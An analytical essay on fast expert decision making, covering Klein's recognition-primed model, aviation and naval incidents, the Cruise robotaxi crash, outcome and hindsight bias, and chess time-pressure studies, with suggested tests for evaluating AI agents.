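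People can also be wrong about which cue they responded to. Near the end of the 1991 Gulf War, Michael Riley, the air defence officer on the British destroyer HMS Gloucester, believed within about five seconds that a new radar blip was an Iraqi missile. American aircraft that had been flying through the same area at the same speed looked the same on his screen. When Klein's team pressed him, he said the blip had seemed to accelerate as it left the coast, but the recording showed no acceleration.

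Rob Ellis, a British defence researcher, found a more likely cue. The missile flew lower than the aircraft, so interference from the land hid it for longer and it first appeared farther out to sea than usual. It would have seemed to cover that distance very fast. If Ellis is right, Riley noticed a real cue but described it wrongly.

Riley waited to act on his first impression until another radar gave the altitude, 44 seconds into the incident. It was 1,000 feet, too low for a returning aircraft, so he fired and destroyed the missile. The whole incident took about 90 seconds, and the ship almost fired too late.

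### When to question a first reading

Klein's model is not very specific about when an expert should stop, as Riley did, to check a first reading. *Metarecognition in Time-Stressed Decision Making* (Cohen, Freeman and Wolf, 1996) addressed this with the recognition/metacognition model, which adds a layer of critical thinking to recognition. *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making* (Cohen, Freeman and Thompson, 1998) developed the model into training for naval officers.

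On this account, skilled people check their interpretation of a situation for three kinds of problem. The first is missing information, as when an aircraft's speed shows that it is military but nothing shows what its pilot intends. The second is conflicting evidence, as when an aircraft heads straight for the ship but at the slow speed of a routine patrol. The third is an unreliable assumption, as when an officer sees a turn towards the ship as hostile, assuming that the pilot has detected it, and then realises that the pilot is too far away to have done so. People try to fix the problem by collecting more data, recalling something relevant or changing an assumption. This may expose another problem, in which case they repeat the process.

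A "quick test" decides whether to start this process and when to stop it. Officers should probably act at once unless three conditions all hold:

- the risk of delay is acceptable
- a mistake would be costly
- the situation is unfamiliar or doubtful in some way.

Riley clearly met the last two conditions, since the blip was ambiguous and he might have shot down an American aircraft. It is less clear whether the delay was acceptable, because he believed he had a minute to live.

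The quick test amounts to judging whether more thinking is worth the delay. It is worthwhile if the chance of a useful correction, multiplied by the loss it would prevent, exceeds the expected loss from the delay. Cohen and colleagues do not suggest that officers calculate this, and they think experience shapes the judgment.

In one of their cases, an aircraft appeared close to a US ship in the Gulf of Sidra, off Libya, flew towards it without answering the radio, and then began to circle. The officer on watch suspected an attack, but could explain the circling only by supposing that the aircraft's radar had broken. The captain thought it might be an American aircraft with a broken radio, flying a triangle to identify itself, although the triangle was a very poor one. Both explanations assumed broken equipment, but an attacker without radar was unlikely to circle in plain view, so the captain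 judged the aircraft friendly. He kept watching it and readied his weapons in case he was wrong, but his judgment was correct.

Cohen and colleagues also teach officers to imagine that an infallible crystal ball has told them their conclusion is wrong. The evidence is still true, so they have to find another explanation for it. If they find one, they can imagine that it is wrong too and look for another. The Israeli general had looked for an innocent explanation and stopped when he couldn't think of one. If he had imagined the crystal ball telling him that the pilot was certainly innocent, he might have kept looking long enough to consider that the pilot was lost.

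AI systems that reason in writing can have similar trouble with a bad start. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) describes a "prefix dominance trap", in which language models commit early to a poor line of reasoning and seldom recover, losing roughly 20% in accuracy. The paper suggests that this may happen partly because the models lack a monitoring process to determine when and how to begin reasoning. Such monitoring would take some of the available time, so an agent in a real-time environment would also need something like the quick test.

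### Whether anything could refute the model

One objection to the RPD model is that it can fit whatever an expert does. Its supporters can say that an expert who acts at once has made a simple match, that one who hesitates is diagnosing, and that one who considers three options is imagining them one at a time. If no behaviour could count against the model, the behaviour of fire commanders is not much evidence for it.

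Klein's best answer is that the model does exclude comparing options side by side. Under the stricter coding rule of the later interview studies, most of the tank cadets' decisions counted against recognition, so the result was not guaranteed. However, this tests only how often people compare options, so a completely mistaken account of how recognition works could still pass.

Other replies are less convincing. ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* calls RPD a "macrocognitive" model, meaning that it chains several mental processes together, and argues that we should judge these processes by how they work together. That may be true of how experts think, but it makes the model even harder to refute. Lipshitz, in *Rigor and Relevance in NDM*, argues that critics mistakenly hold qualitative studies to the standards of experiments. This is a reasonable defence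 of interviewing, but even a perfect interview could not refute a model that fits every possible answer.

Supporters of the approach have accepted part of the criticism. In the 1993 book, Lipshitz asks researchers to move beyond terms like "matching" to "more specific descriptions of how these processes are carried out." *Taking Stock of Naturalistic Decision Making* (Lipshitz, Klein and Orasanu, 2001) still lists the rigour of the field's empirical research among its challenges.

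It seems better to test the model's individual claims, several of which could turn out false. For example, experts' first ideas might usually be unworkable, or experts might carry on even when their expectancies fail.

### A version in software

Programmers who want to build the model have to be specific about it. Fan, Sun and colleagues (2005), in *Extending the Recognition-Primed Decision Model to Support Human-Agent Collaboration*, turned it into a program called R-CAST, which stores each past experience as a set of cues, goals, expectancies and actions. One experience, for enemies moving in parallel towards an airport, has three cues: the units are enemies, they are moving in parallel, and they are heading for the airport. The program works roughly as follows:

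1. For each stored experience, count how many of its cues are true now. Choose the experience with the highest count.
2. Take the plan that goes with it and check that its preconditions hold. Add the plan's effects to the database as if they had already happened, and check whether the goals come true. If either check fails, return to step 1.
3. Carry out the plan while monitoring the expectancies.
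4. If a crucial expectancy fails, search all the stored experiences again. If a less important one fails, keep what has already been done and consider only the extra cues related to the failure.
5. When time runs out, move on to the next task.

The program counts cues, so it gives each one the same weight, which would have been dangerous in the basement fire. Flames in the kitchen, a small house and smoke at the back would all have counted towards a kitchen fire, and only the silence would have counted against it. The program could still have corrected itself in step 4, but only if someone had included noise among the expectancies.

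Fan and colleagues tested R-CAST in a military simulation. In one experiment, an agent used a tank to protect an airport and a supply route from approaching units, most of which changed course partway. Whenever a human partner reported the change in time, the agent dropped its plan and made a new decision. This shows the program can revise a decision, but the human had to notice the change and click a button to report it.

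They then compared six teams of three people with six teams in which agents filled all three roles and one person reported the movement patterns. At the highest speed, the task was almost impossible for the human teams, while the teams with agents still destroyed 36% of the enemies. The difference in supplies delivered was not statistically significant. We can't tell how much RPD contributed, because none of the teams used agents of a different design. Software doesn't have to click through windows, so almost any sensible set of rules might let it outpace three students.

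### Four tests for an AI agent

The model suggests four things an evaluator can observe from an AI agent's behavior: which cues change its action, whether it reacts when something expected doesn't happen, whether its first action is workable, and whether it stays correctable. The tests below are inferences from the model, which Klein developed to describe experienced people.

Passing these tests would not show that an agent thinks like a fire commander. Fan and colleagues use "simulating a plan" to mean a database check, whereas a commander imagines the plan unfolding. A fast planner that compares a thousand options in a tenth of a second could also appear to recognise the situation. This matters because agents that behave alike in the tested cases may behave differently in others. R-CAST would not respond to an eerie silence if nobody had listed noise as a cue, but the lieutenant felt uneasy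 before he could say what was wrong.

Each test pairs a familiar case with a nearly identical one in which a decisive cue has changed. Cohen and colleagues' training includes a similar pair. Officers in a simulation usually hold fire when Iranian F-4 fighters approach fast. After an Iranian boat later fires on them, most of the officers shoot when a similar group of F-4s approaches, even though the rules of engagement, read literally, apply in the same way.

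| What to observe | Familiar case | Near-copy | Good sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cues | A triage agent assesses a man who cannot walk and breathes 20 times a minute | He breathes 36 times a minute, and the agent's rules treat anything over 30 as urgent | It moves him up the queue |
| Expectancies | An agent restarts a faulty server, and the errors stop within 30 seconds | The errors continue | It questions its diagnosis |
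| First action | A rescue agent has to secure a firefighter in a heavy coat, and a ladder belt fits | The person is slender and has no coat, so the belt would slip | It first tries something that would hold |
| Correction | An agent is deleting old files before a disk fills up, and a colleague tells it to carry on | The colleague warns that one folder holds the only copy of some records | It spares the folder |

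The cue test also needs a version with an irrelevant change, such as a different shirt on the injured man. An agent that reclassifies him because of the shirt is oversensitive to changes. The evaluator should also separate cues that usually occur together. In Riley's case, a missile's altitude affected where it first appeared on the radar, and even he could not tell which cue had alarmed him.

In the expectancy test, the two versions should be identical until the moment the errors ought to stop. The evaluator can measure how long the agent takes to change course after that, in seconds or tokens. One more restart may be reasonable, since the lieutenant sprayed the kitchen twice, but a tenth would not be. A simulated basement fire would be a poor test of a language model, because the original case is probably in its training data and the model might repeat the known ending.

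For the first-action test, the evaluator should decide in advance what counts as workable, then score only the first action. The agent should not lose marks because a slightly better option existed, since the recognition-primed model predicts that experts will often miss it. Doing nothing also counts as an action. Evaluators could find decisive cues like the missing coat by interviewing experienced people about their hardest cases, which Roth and colleagues recommend for testing new tools.

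Correction is the easiest of the four to misjudge. R-CAST's human partners could in principle overrule the agent, but Fan and colleagues did not let them do so in the experiments, so we don't know how well that would have worked. An agent that stops for every message would pass the file test but be very easy to sabotage, so the evaluator should include a false alarm that the agent has the means to check. The order of the agent's actions also matters, because a warning comes too late if the agent has already deleted the doubtful folder. The lieutenant's choice left more room for correction, because he could have sent his crew back in if the floor had held.

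## Accident investigations of pilots, a warship and a driverless car

Accident investigators often have better records than interviewers do. A cockpit voice recorder preserves what the pilots said, and a flight data recorder preserves what the plane was doing, so investigators depend much less on memory. But they mostly see decisions that ended badly, which makes it hard to know how often similar decisions end well.

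### Carrying on with the plan

US airlines had 293 accidents between 1978 and 1990. The NTSB carried out major investigations of 75 of them, and in 37 it cited the crew's actions as a cause or a contributing factor. The NTSB's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) identified 302 errors in these 37 accidents, about eight per accident. Of these errors, 51 were tactical decision errors (poor choices about what to do next), and they occurred in 25 of the accidents. Captains, who have the final say, made 49 of the 51.

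The typical error was to do nothing when the situation called for a change. Sixteen times, a captain failed to go around, which means breaking off a landing and climbing away to try again. Airlines set checkpoints for this decision. At 500 feet above the ground, for example, the crew should go around if the plane's speed or rate of descent is outside certain limits. In two of the accidents, the captain passed more than one checkpoint outside the limits and carried on.

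In the recognition-primed decision model's terms, a checkpoint is an expectancy written down in advance. The lieutenant in the basement fire had to sense that something was wrong, but these captains could have seen it on their instruments.

First officers are supposed to speak up in such cases, but 28 of the 51 tactical decision errors went unchallenged. The NTSB suggests that a failure to act is especially hard to challenge. There is often no moment when the captain has clearly failed, so the first officer may keep hoping that the captain is about to act.

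A plan continuation error is keeping to the original plan despite signs that conditions have changed. *Risk Perception* (Orasanu, Fischer and Davison, 2002) reports that about three-quarters of the tactical decision errors were of this kind. The fraction probably refers to accidents, because Orasanu's group counted 19 such errors, which would be 76% of the 25 accidents but only 37% of the 51 tactical decision errors.

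One of their main explanations is that pilots underestimate the risk of continuing. They asked pilots at a major US airline what the word "risk" brought to mind, and 79% of the answers concerned physical safety. But when the pilots rated how often each kind of risk came into their decisions, safety scored well below delays, costs and professional trouble. A captain who considers going around therefore weighs a sure delay against an unlikely crash, which they have probably never experienced.

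These figures do not show how dangerous it is to continue a shaky approach. Nobody does a major investigation of one that ends in a normal landing, so we don't know how many there were for each accident. The board could compare accidents with ordinary flights for one factor, which was who was flying the plane. The captain was flying in more than 80% of the accidents but flies only about half of ordinary flights, because captains and first officers usually take turns. The board drew no conclusion from the difference.

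An evaluator may likewise find that most of an AI agent's failures involve sticking to a plan. Unlike the board, the evaluator can usually also count how often the agent stuck to its plan in successful runs.

### Misreading the situation or choosing the wrong response

Orasanu and Martin (1998), in *Errors in Aviation Decision Making*, used the same accidents to ask what a decision error is. They argue that a crew can err by misreading the situation, and so solving the wrong problem, or by understanding the situation and choosing the wrong response. Taking off with ice on the wings is the first kind of error if the pilot didn't notice the ice, and the second if the pilot noticed it and took off anyway.

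Misreadings are easier to establish than wrong responses, at least in principle, because they can be checked against a fact. Whether a response was wrong depends on the options. If a rule prescribes one response, ignoring it is fairly clearly an error. If a crew has to divert and must choose between an airport with better repair facilities and one with better connections for the passengers, either choice could be reasonable. Sometimes the crew has to invent an option. Orasanu and Martin would then count any solution that meets the goal and the main constraints as a success, even if someone later thinks of a better one.

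They argue that it is better to judge a decision by whether the crew considered the readily available options, took account of the constraints and thought about the consequences than to define an error by its outcome. Two planes may approach the same runway in the same weather, and one may land safely while a sudden change in the wind catches the other. Both crews made the same decision, so it would be odd to call only one of them wrong. Backup systems can also prevent harm after a poor decision, and later events can cause a good one to end badly.

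They acknowledge a gap in this approach. They found their examples in accident reports, so they knew from the bad outcomes where to look. They left open whether anyone could identify the same errors in flights that ended safely.

Later work partly fills the gap. Orasanu and colleagues cite an analysis of incident reports in which pilots, mostly outside the major airlines, described decisions about bad weather. Plan continuation errors appeared in 35% of the reports, and in about two-thirds of those the pilots thought they should have acted differently. The errors could be identified without a crash, though something had presumably gone wrong enough for the pilot to file a report.

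### Thirty-five seconds on US Airways 1549

On January 15, 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 hit a flock of Canada geese shortly after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York. Both engines lost almost all their thrust at roughly 3,000 feet. Three and a half minutes later, Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed the plane on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived.

Investigators wanted to know whether he could have reached a runway, so they had pilots fly the same emergency in a simulator, starting just before the loss of thrust. The NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010) describes 20 runs. The investigators discarded five because of poor data or simulator faults. The other 15 went as follows.

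| Runway | Attempts with an immediate turn | Successful landings |
|---|---|---|
| LaGuardia 22 | 6 | 2 |
| LaGuardia 13 | 7 | 5 |
| Teterboro 19 (New Jersey) | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | 8 |

The simulator results are weaker evidence against Sullenberger than they may seem, even though a runway is normally a much safer place to land than a river. The simulator pilots had been fully briefed, so they knew that both engines were about to fail and that they should turn at once. Sullenberger had to discover how much thrust he had lost and work out what he could still reach.

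The investigators allowed 35 seconds for this and tried a return to LaGuardia's runway 13, which had been the best prospect, but the attempt failed. At 200 knots, a plane covers about two nautical miles in 35 seconds. It also loses height that it cannot regain without thrust. Flight 1549 dropped from 3,060 feet to about 1,650 in 40 seconds.

A single failed run is weak evidence, and it does not show whether a delay of 10 or 20 seconds would have been too long. But the case for landing in the river doesn't depend heavily on that run. Even with a briefing and no delay, 7 of the 15 runs failed, and a direct return to LaGuardia would have taken the plane over Manhattan. Sullenberger told investigators that turning back would have been "an irrevocable choice, eliminating all other options." The NTSB concluded that the river gave the best chance of a survivable accident.

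A fair replay therefore has to include the time needed to recognise the problem. Evaluators can easily break this rule when testing an AI agent, for example by giving another model a written summary that begins with the failure of both engines and asking it what to do. That model doesn't have to recognise the problem, because the summary states it. The comparison would be fairer if the other model received the same raw inputs at the same speed, among enough uneventful runs that it had no reason to expect an emergency.

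It is less clear how much time to allow. If we allow however long the agent took, slow recognition can never count against it. The board's figure of 35 seconds was a judgment. A better figure would come from timing competent people, or other systems, as they face the same emergency without warning.

Judging the crew by whether they followed the checklist in order would also have been a mistake, because it would have counted against one of Sullenberger's best decisions. They used a three-page checklist that Airbus had designed for the failure of both engines above 20,000 feet. The first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart the engines, as the checklist required, because he had no way of knowing that the damage made this hopeless. The crew never reached the part about landing on water. Sullenberger had started the auxiliary power unit, a small backup engine that supplies electricity,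 long before that step in the checklist. This preserved the plane's electrical power and its automatic protection against stalling.

He did, however, have trouble keeping to his intended airspeed, which contributed to the hard landing and the damage to the fuselage, according to the FAA's *US Airways Flight 1549 Accident Board Findings*, the aviation regulator's copy of the board's conclusions. The plane came down at an angle of 3.4 degrees, much steeper than the half a degree assumed in its certification for landing on water. But when briefed pilots aimed for half a degree in a simulator, they came down at between 1.5 and 3.6 degrees in 11 of 12 usable runs. The exception was a test pilot who used an unusual technique. Half a degree is therefore not a reasonable standard for a pilot with one attempt and no engines.

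### The USS Vincennes

The officers of the USS Vincennes had more time than Sullenberger but, unlike him, misunderstood their situation. On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter that was about to attack. Seven minutes passed between the first report of the aircraft and the shooting, according to *A New Look at Decision Making* (Chipman, Klein and Swets, 1990).

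In the same collection, the philosopher Paul Thagard notes that the crew considered the possibility of a commercial airliner and rejected it. Unlike the Israeli general in the Libyan airliner case, they had thought of the right explanation but believed the evidence was against it.

Much of that evidence was false. Officers had reported that the aircraft was descending and speeding up towards the ship. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found from the ship's recorded data that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian identification code. The investigators thought that after an early report of a military code, some of the crew had unconsciously distorted later information to fit an attack. They called this "scenario fulfillment." The ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the airliner did not answer repeated radio warnings.

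In Orasanu and Martin's terms, this was a misreading of the situation. If an F-14 had really been diving towards the ship and ignoring the radio, shooting would have been much easier to defend. Thagard analysed the decision with ECHO, a program that compares rival explanations by how well they fit the evidence and one another. Any such program might well have identified the aircraft as an F-14 too if its input had included a report that the aircraft was descending.

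The captain of the Vincennes was relying on what his officers told him, so, as in the Navy's simulator tests, the error can be found only by comparing those beliefs with the sensor data. The correct altitude was already in the ship's system, whereas Michael Riley, on HMS Gloucester, waited for the altitude before he fired.

The same comparison is useful in an AI system where one model summarises the sensor data and another decides what to do, because the second model may reason soundly from a false summary.

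### The Cruise robotaxi

On October 2, 2023, a driverless car in San Francisco also misread what was in front of it. A Cruise robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were crossing an intersection side by side. A woman crossing the street against the signal had stopped in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her without braking and threw her in front of the robotaxi, which ran over her, stopped, and then moved off again, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with severe injuries.

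Cruise (2024) released two reports it had commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined how the company had dealt with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined what the software had done. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that the law firm's clients were Cruise and its owner, General Motors. Exponent's report also has large redactions. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, by the safety engineer Philip Koopman (2024), combines the two reports into one timeline. The main events follow, timed from the moment the robotaxi touched the pedestrian.

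| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | She steps into the crosswalk. The robotaxi is moving at about 5.5 mph and speeding up. |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane. It is now moving at about 13.5 mph. |
| −4.8 | The software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan cross, but it does not consider that they may collide. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her. |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of where it will hit her. |
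| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software orders it to brake and steer. |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph. |
| 1.78 | It stops. |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again. |
| 8.8 | It stops for good. |

The software detected the collision but misclassified it as a side impact. Just before contact, the relevant laser sensors detected only her raised leg, which was sticking out towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car when she was in front of it. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but the software gave the milder response for a side impact and pulled the car over to the outermost lane, out of the traffic.

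The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not treat the spot where the car had stopped as an acceptable place to stop. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not identify them. The car finally stopped because its wheels were turning at different rates, which the software treated as a fault in the vehicle. Otherwise the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

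The software assessed the situation incorrectly, but its response was also poor. Exponent explains that after a collision it treated anything that was not a vehicle as a possible person. There was therefore reason to allow that the car had hit someone, and the software had no reliable record of where that person was. Like the lieutenant in the basement fire, it needed an action that was safe under most explanations. Staying still was that action, because moving was risky on almost any interpretation of those facts.

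The car was also under no time pressure. It had stopped, and it waited only a twentieth of a second before moving again. Remote assistants, who could see and hear what was happening, connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over by then. Exponent concludes that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

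Koopman recommends that a driverless car wait briefly for remote assistance after a collision. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) makes the same recommendation and adds that a safety driver could also have prevented the dragging. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have wanted its cars to clear the road quickly because they had been criticized for blocking traffic.

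The robotaxi's first impact with her is harder to judge. Exponent calculates that the car could have avoided her by starting to brake 0.78 seconds before contact. But she landed in its lane at that moment, so the calculation allows no time for recognising her, the same flaw as in the immediate turns to LaGuardia. Exponent also argues that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her, since people need about 1.5 seconds to respond to an obvious hazard and two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected one at night.

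Koopman objects that Exponent keeps changing its standard of comparison. Exponent treats the car as more capable than a person when the car speeds up towards a pedestrian because it predicts that she will be gone in time, but compares it with an ordinary driver when it fails to brake. The objection seems fair. The software had 2.9 seconds after the Nissan struck her, close by and in view of a camera. Many people could not have used that time, but fast reactions are a large part of the safety case for driverless cars.

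Regulators found fault with both the car and the company. The NHTSA's *PE23018 Close Resume* (2025) records that Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles because it could pull over after a collision when it should have stayed still. Cruise said that a car with the updated software would have stayed still after the October 2 collision. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits. It said that the cars were unsafe for public operation and that Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the day after the crash. The state's utilities commission also accused Cruise of giving it incomplete information.

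Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise tried to show officials the full video, in several cases over a faulty internet connection, and waited for them to ask about the dragging. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging. An evaluator who relies on a developer's account of an incident may judge only the part the developer chose to describe.

### Judging with the result in view

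Everyone who studies these cases knows how they ended. Experiments suggest that this affects people's verdicts even when they think it shouldn't.

In 1988, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey published five studies of outcome bias, which is rating the same decision as better or worse according to how it turned out. In the first, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). One concerned a 55-year-old man who had stopped working because of chest pain. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeded, and in another the man died. On average, the students gave decisions higher ratings when the outcome was good.

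The students had all the information the physician had, and the man's death did not change the 8%. Those the researchers asked said they should not consider the outcome, but they considered it anyway. In 2023, Aiyer and colleagues repeated the experiment online with nearly 700 people and found the same bias.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overrate how foreseeable a result was once you know it. In 1975, Baruch Fischhoff gave students a short account of the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked them to judge from it how likely each of four possible results had been. One group did not learn how the war ended. Each of the other four groups read that a different one of the four results had occurred.

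| Result | Average estimate without knowing the result | Average estimate after reading that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

At least three of the four groups had read a false result, yet it still seemed more predictable to them. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the result, and the bias remained. A large replication by Chen and colleagues in 2021 also found the bias.

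Hindsight makes it hard to say how foreseeable the Cruise crash was. Cruise staff thought it unreasonable to expect the software to predict that the Nissan would throw a pedestrian into its lane. Koopman sees several warning signs that the software should have acted on, but he was writing after the crash. Researchers could make progress by showing the car's video to people who had not heard of the case, stopping it when the Nissan hits the pedestrian, and asking what they would do next.

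Evaluators of AI agents can routinely show raters each record only up to the moment of action, mix safe runs with failures, and have raters commit to a rating before learning how the run ended.

The result still helps investigators find out what happened. Baron and Hershey's students had all the relevant facts, but investigators rarely start with them. If the robotaxi had pulled over without anyone underneath, Cruise might never have discovered that its map was wrong or that its software could confuse a frontal impact with a side impact. A bad result is a good reason to examine a decision closely, but the decision must then be judged by what the agent could have known.

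### Whether the hurry was avoidable

Some agents have little time because of what they did earlier. In December 1978, a United Airlines crew approaching Portland, Oregon, circled for about an hour while they dealt with a landing gear problem and prepared the passengers for an emergency landing. The plane ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. This is one of the 37 accidents in the NTSB's review. Once the engines began to fail, the captain had very little time and no good options. He could have landed at almost any point in the previous hour, so judging only the last few minutes would miss his main error.

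The Cruise robotaxi reduced its own time to react within a few seconds. While the woman was crossing its lane, it more than doubled its speed because it predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. The prediction was correct, but the higher speed left the car less time to react when she came back. At 18 mph, it covered the last 21.5 feet in about 0.8 seconds, which would have taken almost 1.5 seconds at a steady 10 mph. Koopman adds that speeding up towards a pedestrian in a crosswalk is inconsistent with California's traffic law.

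An agent can also act to give itself more time to decide. A go-around uses fuel and causes a delay, but it gives the crew several minutes to sort out a bad approach. Staying still after a collision blocks a lane, but it lets somebody look under the car. An evaluator can ask whether such an action was available, what its drawbacks would have been, and whether the agent took it. Flight 1549 had no such option, because a plane without thrust cannot put off landing. Waiting for advice can also be dangerous, for example when a car has stopped on a railway crossing.

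An agent can delay a decision sensibly only if it knows roughly how much time it has. Orasanu and Martin count misjudging the available time as a way of misreading the situation. The Portland crew behaved as though they had more time than they did, and the robotaxi moved off after a twentieth of a second when it could have waited for minutes.

It seems best to ask separately whether the choice was reasonable in the time that remained and whether the agent should have had more time. The robotaxi's late braking might have been reasonable, at least by human standards, but the speed that left it so little time is much harder to defend. A single verdict would either excuse the speed or fault the braking for it.

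American courts have had to decide how far back to look when judging a police officer's split-second decision to shoot. In 2016, a Texas officer named Roberto Felix stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid tolls linked to the car he was driving. Felix ordered him to get out, but Barnes turned the ignition back on and the car began to move. Felix jumped onto the doorsill and, about two seconds later, fired into the car and killed him. The lower courts considered only those two seconds, because their rule was to ask whether the officer was in danger at the moment he used force. They ruled in Felix's favour because he was clinging to a moving car.

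In May 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that rule in *Barnes v. Felix*. Judges must still allow for officers having to make split-second decisions, but they must consider all the circumstances, and Justice Elena Kagan wrote that this inquiry "has no time limit." Earlier events can help either side. For example, an ambiguous movement may reasonably seem more dangerous if the driver has already threatened an officer, and less so if the driver has been calm and cooperative.

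Felix was in danger when he fired, but largely because he had jumped onto a moving car. The Court sent the case back without deciding whether an officer's part in creating the danger should count against him.

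## Experiments on people deciding under time limits

Interviews and accident investigations provide little evidence of how good fast choices usually are. Experiments are better suited to measuring this because researchers can set the time limit and score every choice.

### Chess with less time

Chess is convenient for such experiments because a strong player or a computer can rate each move separately from the result of the game. A player who blunders may still win if the opponent doesn't notice.

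In 1988, Calderwood, Klein and Crandall compared three chess masters with three class B players, who are fairly strong amateurs. The players had 90 minutes for 40 moves in some games and played others at blitz speed, usually about five minutes per player for the whole game. A chess expert rated the moves. The amateurs played worse in blitz, while the masters seemed unaffected, as one would expect if masters mostly decide by recognition.

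Six players is a very small sample. Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, add that in the slow games the expert's ratings did not distinguish the masters from the amateurs, though the masters should have won nearly every game against them. Ratings that missed such a large difference in skill could also have missed a decline in the masters' play.

Gobet and Simon report in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* that the world champion Garry Kasparov played only slightly below his usual strength against about half a dozen strong opponents at once, which left him little time for each move. His rating in these matches was 2646, compared with his usual 2750. Critics reply that this drop would have moved him from first in the world to about 60th. By the standard rating formula, a player rated 2750 should score about 65% against one rated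 2646. Recognition evidently let Kasparov play very well with little time, but he still played considerably better with more.

Players' blitz results largely match their rankings from slower games, which is another argument for recognition. But they would also match if time pressure made everyone worse by the same amount, so this is weak evidence about whether experts need time.

Vidulich and Tsang's own study is much stronger evidence. They compared games that 20 grandmasters played at a Dutch tournament in 1998 and 1999 with blitz games between the same opponents. A computer program measured how much worse each move was than the best one it could find, in pawns (being one pawn ahead is a considerable advantage).

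| | Standard games | Blitz games |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per move | 3 minutes | 7.5 seconds |
| Share of moves with an error | 20% | 27% |
| Average size of an error, in pawns | 0.98 | 1.45 |
| Average loss per move, in pawns | 0.20 | 0.38 |

Eighteen of the 20 players did worse in blitz. Players who lost standard games gave away an average of 0.39 pawns per move, so a typical grandmaster in blitz played about as badly as a grandmaster losing a standard game. The blitz moves were still very good by anyone else's standards. Our judgment of the fast play therefore depends on whether we compare it with what most people could do or with what the same player could do given three minutes.

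### Fast by choice and fast by necessity

Vidulich and Tsang also examined 11 world championship matches, in which each player had 150 minutes for the first 40 moves. They called a move fast if it took less than a minute. Fast moves generally had a lower average loss than slow ones, presumably because the champions moved quickly when the position was easy. But just before the 40-move deadline, the losses on fast moves rose sharply. Fast moves were also worse when the player had five minutes or less left than when more time remained.

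In the five moves after the deadline, the players slowed down and their errors fell substantially. This suggests that time pressure was at least part of the cause of the earlier errors, though harder positions late in the game may also have contributed. The study could not measure exactly how long anyone thought, because chess players can also think during their opponent's turn.

The difficulty of a chess position may affect errors more than the time available. Pacific Standard's *Why Do People Make Mistakes in Chess (or Medicine or Driving)?* describes an analysis in which one extra bad move among five possible moves raised the error rate about as much as a 600-point drop in rating. Time made almost no difference unless the player had less than 10 seconds for a move. The Dutch blitz games averaged less than that. But an earlier study found that grandmasters also made more and larger errors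 in games with about a minute per move, so the threshold probably varies with the player and the position.

Averaging over all of an AI agent's fast choices may make fast choices look safer than they are, since many of them will be easy. It would be better to record how much time the agent had left at each choice and to compare choices of similar difficulty.

### Are first ideas the best ones?

The recognition-primed decision model implies that an expert's first option is usually workable. *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess* (Klein, Wolf and colleagues, 1995) tested this by asking players to think aloud while choosing a move. The first moves players considered were much better than moves picked at random. Random moves are a weak baseline, because many legal moves in chess are terrible, but the result suggests that recognition helps players before they compare any options.

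In 2003, Johnson and Raab showed handball players videos of attacks and froze the picture at the moment of decision. The players named the first action that came to mind, then any others they could think of, and finally the one they thought best. Earlier options tended to be better than later ones. Johnson and Raab proposed that experienced players rely on a "take the first" rule. *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022) describes the rule as generating a few options that fit the situation and probably choosing the first. In its chess experiment, weaker players were more vulnerable in tactical positions than in strategic ones, especially under time pressure.

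Moxley and colleagues (2012) got a less favourable result for first ideas. They gave chess players five minutes to find the best move in each of several tactical positions while thinking aloud. A computer then evaluated the first move each player mentioned and the move they finally chose. The stronger group had an average chess rating of 2194 and the weaker group 1836. In both groups the final moves were better than the first ones, especially in difficult positions, where players also changed their minds more often.

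| Share of final choices that were the first move mentioned | Easy positions | Difficult positions |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger players | 73% | 22% |
| Weaker players | 50% | 25% |

The handball and chess results are compatible. Suppose a player thinks of three moves, worth 8, 5 and 9 points in that order. The later two average 7 points, which is worse than the first, but the player still gains a point by considering them and choosing the last. Generating more options can therefore help even if they are worse on average, provided the player can tell which one is best and has enough time, which handball players often lack in the middle of an attack.

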